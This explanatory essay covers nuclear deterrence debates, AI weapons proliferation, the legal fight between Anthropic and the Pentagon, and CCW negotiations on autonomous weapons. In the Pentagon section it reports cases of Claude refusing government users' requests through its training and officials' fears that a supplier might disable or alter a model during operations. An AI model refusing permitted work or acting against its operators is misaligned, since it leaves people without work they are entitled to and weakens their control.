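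Nuclear weapons might save enough lives by preventing ordinary wars to make up for a rare disaster. So the debate between Sagan and Waltz isn't quite the unfair fight described in the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), in which Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. Suppose two rivals without the bomb would fight a war that killed 100,000 people every 20 years, an average of 5,000 deaths a year. If the bomb prevented those wars but created a yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed ten million, it would save lives on average only if that chance were below 1 in 2,000.

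Nuclear weapons save lives if *q* × 10,000,000 < 5,000, so *q* must be below 0.05 percent

The pair would therefore have to avoid nuclear war for 2,000 years on average. India and Pakistan have avoided one for the 28 years since their 1998 tests. That is expected if the yearly chance of war is 0.05 percent, but it is also quite likely if the chance is 1 percent, so the record so far cannot show that Waltz was right about them.

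### Counting people instead of states

The American scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that a country cannot keep nuclear weapons and remain a democracy. Constitutions make it hard to start a war. In the United States, Congress has to debate and declare war, and then many citizens have to agree to fight. Nuclear weapons can be launched without either step. President Nixon reportedly told members of Congress in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, millions of people would be dead. In Scarry's view, citizens who have no say in the gravest thing a government can do are living under a monarch, whatever the rest of the constitution provides.

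Elected legislatures fund these arsenals every year, and voters know that the president they elect will control them, so there is some consent. A legislature could also require its approval for any first use of nuclear weapons. Scarry's argument is strongest for a country that plans to fire within minutes of a warning, because no parliament could meet in time. It is weaker for Britain, whose submarine-based missiles leave time for a debate, although British law doesn't require one.

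Scarry counts the people who have the final word on using nuclear weapons, and by that count nine nuclear states may mean little more than nine people. Some of them may not be the elected leaders. According to Sagan, Benazir Bhutto has stated that as Pakistan's prime minister she was not consulted before the military ordered the assembly of its first nuclear weapon in 1990. A treaty that limits the number of states with a weapon does nothing to spread control among more people within each state. Autonomous weapons would extend this concentration of control to ordinary war, where a leader has so far needed soldiers who could refuse.

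### The same rule for everyone

A ban that applies to every state avoids Singh's complaint. India, which refused the nuclear treaty, was an original member of the conventions against chemical and biological weapons, and Singh cited this as proof that India objected to discrimination. The table compares the Chemical Weapons Convention with the two nuclear treaties.

| Treaty | In force since | Who may have the weapon | Members | Main holders inside? |
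|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Five states | About 190 | Five of the nine |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Nobody | 193 | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | Nobody | 75 | None |

The chemical ban succeeded largely because the biggest owners wanted it. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Gas had limited value against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and both countries kept nuclear weapons for deterrence. The ban sets the same rules for all its members, but enforcement depends on the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the international investigation into gas attacks in Syria, its ally. Unequal rules on nuclear weapons can also undermine the chemical ban. Egypt has refused to join it while Israel, its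 neighbour, stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The 2021 nuclear ban has the same simple rule, but no nuclear state has joined it. All nine boycotted its first review conference, which ended on December 4, 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty's members called on the nine to keep their weapons under human control and warned that AI in command and warning systems could raise the risks. Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the treaty, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers, because Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France had widened its compensation law. Those measures deal with harm from past tests and do not remove any warheads. Supporters hope the ban will slowly make nuclear weapons shameful to own. This is possible, but there is little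 sign of it yet in the nine nuclear states.

### One authority to stop everyone

Some weapons might be so easy to make that neither a treaty nor deterrence could contain them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that destroys any civilization that discovers it, unless that civilization is governed very differently from ours.

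Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that the real bomb would need rare material and large factories. A few people among billions would want to destroy a city, and in that world they could. Deterrence would fail because some of them would not mind dying. Bostrom concludes that survival would require extremely effective policing that could watch everyone and step in before an attack, and a global authority strong enough to settle conflicts between states. He discusses constant surveillance through devices that everybody has to wear. He does not recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could use such powers.

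Dictatorships have often fallen when a leader died and the successors quarrelled, or when their people could see that life was better abroad. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would leave no better-off countries for comparison and no foreign armies to intervene, so a tyranny that took control of it could last indefinitely, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

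Suppose that without a central authority, the world has a 10 percent chance over a century of ruin from some cheap weapon. An authority would cut that to 1 percent but would have a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk would then be about 6 percent, so the authority would be worth having. If the chance of tyranny were 15 percent, it would not be. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, and the risk of tyranny depends on how many people could control the authority and whether anyone could remove them. The atomic authority Baruch proposed would have had much narrower powers than Bostrom's, but the plan still failed, partly because the Soviet Union expected Americans to run it.

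### Do AI weapons spread or concentrate?

Nuclear weapons are hard to make, which has kept the number of states that hold them small even where treaties failed. Cheap drones lack that barrier. Choussat argues that restrictions on them have mostly failed because their designs are simple, their chips and memory are ordinary consumer goods, and Russia and China are willing to export military models to allies. Sanctions on computer chips have not stopped Russia from building large numbers of drones. Even Ukraine, which is not one of the world's big economies, builds millions of them, though many of the parts come from China.

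The most capable AI is much more concentrated. Choussat expects the United States and China to have fully autonomous drones first, because they have precision manufacturing and AI good enough to speed up military research. But both already have nuclear weapons, so they would gain little beyond a further deterrent around Taiwan or a cheaper way to carry out assassinations. Weaker states would gain more, and some might pass the weapons to terrorists they sponsor.

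Zaidi and Dafoe say AI is harder to keep in a few hands than nuclear technology was in the 1940s, because private companies develop it, much of the science is public, and the barriers to using it are lower. But they also note that more warheads add little once a country can absorb a first strike and still destroy its enemy, while no similar plateau is in sight for AI. A country that is somewhat behind in AI may therefore stay at a disadvantage however much it builds.

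Waltz's case for the spread of nuclear weapons is weaker when applied to AI weapons. He noted that the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, whereas a better missile does not make the enemy's missiles useless, because missiles don't have to fight one another. But drones do fight one another, and interceptor drones already hunt attack drones over Ukraine. A country with last year's software might lose most of its fleet to a country with this year's, and its weapons would then no longer work as a deterrent.

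An attack on civilians can succeed without defeating the enemy's military, as long as some drones get through. AI weapons might let one or two countries defeat any army, while also letting many governments and some armed groups massacre a city. Nuclear weapons combined these dangers to a lesser degree, because the materials are hard to get and few countries have been able to build them. The prediction about AI weapons is still speculative, since nobody has used autonomous drones to do either.

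### Lead, deter, share or ban

Amodei wants democracies to lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he thinks they should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He would ban them from using it for mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but he does not rule out autonomous weapons. Abroad, he would let democratic intelligence services use AI to weaken autocracies from within.

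This strategy assumes that democracies can get ahead and stay ahead, that a government that has just acquired overwhelming force will obey the limits, and that the leading country will still be a democracy in twenty years. It also depends on rivals accepting that they are behind. The United States was a democracy with a monopoly in 1946, and Stalin responded by building a bomb as fast as he could. A government in Beijing that reads about plans to undermine it from inside has reason to do the same. Amodei would presumably answer that Beijing will race anyway, as Stalin had already begun to do before Baruch spoke. That is a fair reply, but it means the lead has to be large enough to survive the race it helps to cause. Other critics, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers to win regulation that would handicap competitors.

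*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes deterrence among the great powers and keeping the technology from everyone else. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing the data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments would also track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and guard the most capable models from theft, to keep both from terrorists and rogue states. The United States would build more of its own chips and drones.

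The deterrence half of the proposal assumes that states can see a rival's breakthrough coming, agree on what counts as too far, and stop it without starting a war. Sagan's history is discouraging. He lists the avoidance of preventive war as the first requirement of stable deterrence, but this proposal depends on the threat of preventive attack. The attacks could be much milder than a nuclear strike, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres far from cities to help keep them that way, but a general who expects sabotage might still strike first.

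The denial half assumes a bottleneck in supply. A bottleneck is plausible for the chips that train the largest models, because very few factories can make them. It seems wrong to assume one for small drones, for the reasons given by Choussat, who works at Hendrycks's centre. Controls on chips might keep a rogue state from inventing new weapons with AI but do little to stop it from copying existing ones.

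States could also share the technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and inspects their plants in return. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) presents partial measures of this kind as a more realistic model for AI than a monopoly. The case for sharing depends on other countries being able to check what recipients do with the technology, or on the technology helping defenders more than attackers, and neither is certain. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing only defences, such as interceptors and detection systems, would be safer, though the software that steers an interceptor into a drone could probably be adapted to guide attack drones.

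An equal ban depends on the strongest military powers being willing to lose the weapon to keep others from having it. They were willing to give up gas because it was of limited use on the battlefield. Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so no army will give them up, and any ban that the main holders would sign has to cover something narrower. An obvious candidate is a ban on swarms that hunt people regardless of who they are, since a professional army loses little by renouncing them. The weaker states Choussat describes would gain most from such swarms and have the least reason to join, so a ban would also need inspections and a credible promise to protect countries that gave the weapons up. Choussat warns that non-proliferation and investment in defences work only before a threat has materialised. It is too late for that with small explosive drones, but no government is known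 to have built a swarm for killing civilians.

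## Should governments or AI companies set the limits on military AI?

Any ban on AI weapons would depend on governments complying with it. In the United States, Anthropic tried to set its own limits by refusing to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, replied that no supplier may restrict lawful military uses, and it excluded the company from its contracts. Two federal courts have reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite results. They had to decide only whether the government had treated Anthropic unlawfully, not who should set the limits.

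### How the dispute began

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Military customers already had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

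That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The same month, American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify this as the operation whose use of Claude the company had questioned. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a Pentagon software contractor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin found no sign that anyone had tried to stop Claude's use. Officials still cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

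On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to take Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to do that.

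Hegseth signed the formal exclusions on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here". According to the email's text in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, the only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on bulk data collection. This suggests that the two sides had nearly settled their differences over weapons, although neither had signed an agreement.

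The military was still using Claude in late March to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### Two statutes, two answers

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two statutes, which send legal challenges to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to one exclusion and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The challenge to the other exclusion went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

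Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". On April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the other exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the harm of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

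On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion it was reviewing in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Defense procurement statute | Government-wide procurement statute |
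|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, or extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California (Lin) | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Exclusion unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

Lin concluded that the defense statute covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms.

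The government-wide statute does not contain the word "adversary", and Katsas read "manipulate" to cover any deliberate control over how a product works, whatever the motive. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, though he said he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He also accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under her statute, so the two rulings are compatible on this question.

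Henderson thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it. The list begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, so a final catch-all would normally cover only similar acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* shows that the majority's reading could let the government call a software firm a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Every large AI company also trains its models to refuse some requests, so all of them would meet this part of the definition, and the Secretary could choose which to exclude. He must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do, but the majority deferred to him on both points.

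The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the wording of the statutes cannot explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael had complained in his risk assessment of its hostile manner in the press. The Pentagon had also accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. The appeals court found instead that the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's public views for years and acted only when he refused the new clause. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online, which were much more openly punitive than the formal exclusion.

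On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that applies to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by late November, so the exclusion remained in force.

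### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that command belongs to officials who answer to the public. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts, while nobody elected Amodei. Katsas ended his opinion on this point, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

The Pentagon also argues that software that might refuse an order endangers troops. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, his objection is understandable, because a commander under attack could not wait for a company to approve an exception. Lin, however,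 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the limits themselves.

This second argument treats a contract term and a refusal by the software as the same thing. The two limits were promises by the Pentagon. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot change or shut down a model installed on the Pentagon's own systems. Michael stated under oath on March 17 that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second statement a week later, he dropped that claim and mentioned only the risk in future updates.

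A refusal that comes from training is a more serious problem, because it can happen whatever the contract allows. The appeals court relied on cases in which Claude had refused requests from government users. In one case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon can test each model before installing it, but no test can cover every situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

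The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. It also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract, so signing the clause would not have removed the risk. The argument about refusals therefore supports careful testing of all AI models more than excluding one supplier.

The argument about command is stronger. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to one that takes the business, becomes essential to military operations and then keeps control over some lawful uses.

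### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise. Katsas described the prospect of AI models "hallucinating inappropriate targets" as deeply sobering.

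A company that trains a model probably knows more about its failures than a customer does, which is a good reason to warn the customer but a weaker reason to forbid the use. The military routinely tests weapons and could decide for itself that Claude isn't ready. The argument will also stop applying once models are good enough, and Amodei has not ruled out building a large drone fleet one day.

The argument for the limit on surveillance is different. Amodei thought AI would make possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Reading such records for a whole population would take a great many people, but AI could combine them into a file on every citizen. This argument would apply even if the model made no mistakes. It is also a judgment about what the law should be, and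 in a democracy legislators normally make that judgment.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that no supplier has to sell its product for every use. Lin and the government agreed on nearly all of this. She wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. If the Pentagon had simply ended the contract, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

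The real legal dispute was therefore over the penalties for refusing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, asks whether a transport contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply-chain risk. The appeals court doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much, because the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A small firm that depends on defense contracts might not have survived the label, so it would have had far more reason to give in.

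By mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On November 20 Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms forbid uses such as weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which supports the administration, reports that Anthropic does allow weapons development. Anthropic's known ban on weapons development covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons.

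### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It later published some of the wording, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety software. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreement "safety theater".

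Amodei was angry and was writing about a competitor, but the limit on weapons does have an obvious weakness. It forbids only what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids, so if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the contract's limit would relax too.

In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February 2026.

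| Company | Uses the Pentagon may make | Limits beyond existing law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most military uses, until its exclusion | No fully autonomous weapons, no mass domestic surveillance |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Technical safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| Google | Any lawful purpose (reported) | A statement of intended use, with no veto |
| xAI | All lawful purposes (reported) | None known |

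Since Hegseth's order in January and the presidential memorandum in June, a company that wants to set its own limits has had little chance of a new government contract. Some employees disagree with their employers, and staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Who would hold the veto?

Soldiers can check a ruler's power by refusing orders, and an AI company might be able to do the same by refusing to supply the military. But a company's refusal stops the government only if no other supplier will step in.

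chance that the government is refused = (chance that one supplier refuses)^(number of able suppliers)

If each supplier has an even chance of refusing, a government that depends on one supplier is refused half the time, but a government with four to choose from is refused by all of them only about 6 percent of the time. Even if each of the four had a 90 percent chance of refusing, at least one would agree about a third of the time. These figures assume that suppliers decide independently, which is not really true, and the treatment of Anthropic probably makes the other companies less likely to refuse. One company's refusal therefore mostly delays the government. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

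If the military depended on one supplier, that company's veto would have real force, and it would matter a great deal who ran the company. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's account of the filing, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. That control ends only after the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Neither voters nor ordinary shareholders can remove the trustees or the founders.

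Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation would have had some merit if Anthropic had been the only supplier, because its seven founders and a few trustees could then have threatened to withhold the software until a government changed its policy.

Even so, a company's veto is much less dangerous than command of an army, because the company can withhold a tool but cannot order an attack or arrest a legislature. While several suppliers compete, a veto spreads power a little more widely, because a president needs the agreement of one more group. It would concentrate power if the company could also change how installed weapons behave, since it could then use force itself or prevent others from using it. Lin found that Anthropic has no such access to the models on the Pentagon's systems. A government that buys autonomous weapons should insist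 on the same arrangement, whatever it thinks of the company.

A company's limits also last only as long as its leaders want them. Anthropic's share structure makes it hard for investors to force the founders to drop the two limits, but nobody outside the company can make the founders keep them. Google dropped its pledge on weapons after less than seven years.

### What "lawful" allows

Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the law and the Pentagon's own rules set the limits on military AI. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, and the Congressional Research Service has repeatedly pointed out that it does not prohibit such weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet that standard without anyone approving each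 target.

The directive does require realistic testing. Senior officials must also review and approve most new weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before the weapons enter service. Some defensive systems, such as warships' automatic guns, are exempt. Under the 2023 version, the officials who approve development are the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

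These reviews might well stop an unreliable weapon, but they are a poor check on a president, who appoints the officials and can replace them. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In its annual defense acts, Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons that officials approve. It has also declared that people must stay involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Legislators can learn from the reports what the Pentagon is doing with autonomous weapons, but none of these measures forbids any such weapon.

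In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a law much closer to Anthropic's two limits. It would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without a person's authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Another Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

A statute would answer the strongest objection to Anthropic's position, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by changing companies, and a president could not cancel it alone. Amodei has accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies. But legislators often see little of what happens on classified networks. They would need inspectors with access to those networks to check whether the military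 was obeying the law, and people inside the military and the companies willing to report violations.

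## Could a treaty keep autonomous weapons under human control?

An act of Congress would bind only the American military. Governments that want rules for every army have been discussing them since 2014 under the CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Most members now want a protocol on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they could not get every member to agree even to start negotiating one.

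### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most of these governments would ban the autonomous weapons that seem impossible to use lawfully and regulate the others. The ICRC would ban any weapon whose effects its user cannot predict and limit, such as a drone that changes what it treats as a target after launch. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes forbidding any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty against landmines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get these weapons if armies develop them.

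All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, with limits on what they may attack, where, for how long and under whose supervision. The ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out targets such as a bus carrying soldiers, which may be lawful to attack but could be carrying commuters by the time a drone finds it.

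Limits on place and time help because the number of mistakes grows with both:

expected mistakes = civilian lookalikes per km² per hour × area × hours × share the software gets wrong

Suppose two civilian vehicles that resemble armoured ones cross each square kilometre every hour, and the software mistakes one in 100 for a target. A group of drones searching 10 square kilometres for two hours would make 0.4 mistakes on average. Enough drones to search 100 square kilometres for a whole day would make 48. A supervisor who could recall the drones might prevent some of these mistakes, but only by noticing them in time.

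In early September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on a working definition of an autonomous weapon, after years without one. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its owner rarely used that mode. A weapon does not count if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular group of targets, such as one column of tanks at a crossroads, but it does count if they tell it to attack any tank in the valley.

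The group reached this agreement by dropping much of the rest of its draft. In August the draft still banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, a ban the ICRC called essential, but the final version does not. It also lacks the earlier requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, and that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. States agreed that using these weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment", but listed only a few basic measures to explain what that means.

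### The November conference

The CCW's members took up the experts' report at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating binding rules and finish within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, published a news item titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

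Under the CCW's consensus rule, any member can block a decision. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept but would not commit to a binding treaty. Russia had used the rule before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how members had to hold that year's annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted outside observers. In 2026, procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members were following the existing protocols.

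Early on Saturday, November 21, the members settled on a weaker mandate, under which the experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. But the 2028 decision will also need consensus, so Russia or any other member can block a binding treaty then. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that governments have negotiated whole treaties in 15 months.

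Several governments had explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September. The table draws on the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Government or body | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough. People should control these weapons, but each state should decide how. |
| United States | The experts need more time, probably several years, to clarify how existing law applies. States should exchange information on their practices voluntarily. |
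| Israel | Discussion should continue in the CCW. The experts' report does not settle what kind of instrument, if any, should follow. |
| China | Rules should continue to develop, under a new mandate that everyone accepts. |
| India | The experts should keep deliberating, without stigmatizing the technology or creating rival talks elsewhere. |
| ICRC | States should start negotiating a binding protocol now and settle the open questions there. |

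The ICRC's representative told delegates that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", so the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

By November, the Guardian counted China and Ukraine among the states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. China may give up little by supporting one. In earlier CCW papers, it defined the weapons it would ban as ones that, among other things, could evolve on their own and that nobody could stop once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. Ukraine, which LB.ua also lists as open to a protocol, could lose much more. Many of its drones hunt individual soldiers, and the ICRC's version would forbid them to do so without a pilot, even where Russian jamming makes piloting impossible.

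Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian. Russia's obstruction therefore helped these governments, which could let Moscow take the blame.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block its resolutions. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted to call for negotiations on an instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A year earlier the committee had approved a milder text by 156 votes to 5. The increase may only reflect attendance, because the 2025 text won 164 votes in the full Assembly a few weeks later, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The 2025 resolution asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", while the 2026 one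 asked for the negotiations themselves, though neither is binding.

### What could inspectors see?

Even a binding protocol would be hard to verify. Chemical weapons inspectors had physical stockpiles to check, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. A government that wanted a new stockpile would need chemicals and a plant to make it.

An autonomous drone can look exactly like a piloted one, with the same camera, small computer and explosive. An inspector could examine every drone in a depot without knowing what software technicians would install that night. The ICRC's proposed distinction between weapons that attack people and weapons that attack tanks is even harder to check, because the two may differ only in a file describing their targets.

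Inspectors could ask to read the software, but an army has good reason to refuse, because an enemy who knew how a weapon chose its targets could learn to fool it. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

Records of each attack might be easier to check than the weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states record the human decision behind every strike and keep the records themselves. The army's computers would calculate a short digital fingerprint of each record, and an altered record would produce a completely different one. The army would deposit the fingerprints with an international body, which could later ask to see particular records and check them against the fingerprints.

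A small sample could go a long way. Suppose one strike in 100 broke the rules and inspectors checked 300 strikes at random.

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A sample of the same size would work as well for the nearly 357,000 missions that Ukraine's drone units flew in April 2026 as for 10,000. But a fingerprint proves only that nobody changed a record after depositing it. A dishonest army could leave strikes out, invent an officer's approval or have an officer approve every strike without checking it. Few armies would let outsiders choose which wartime strikes to examine. This method might keep a fairly honest government within the rules, but it could not expose one determined to cheat.

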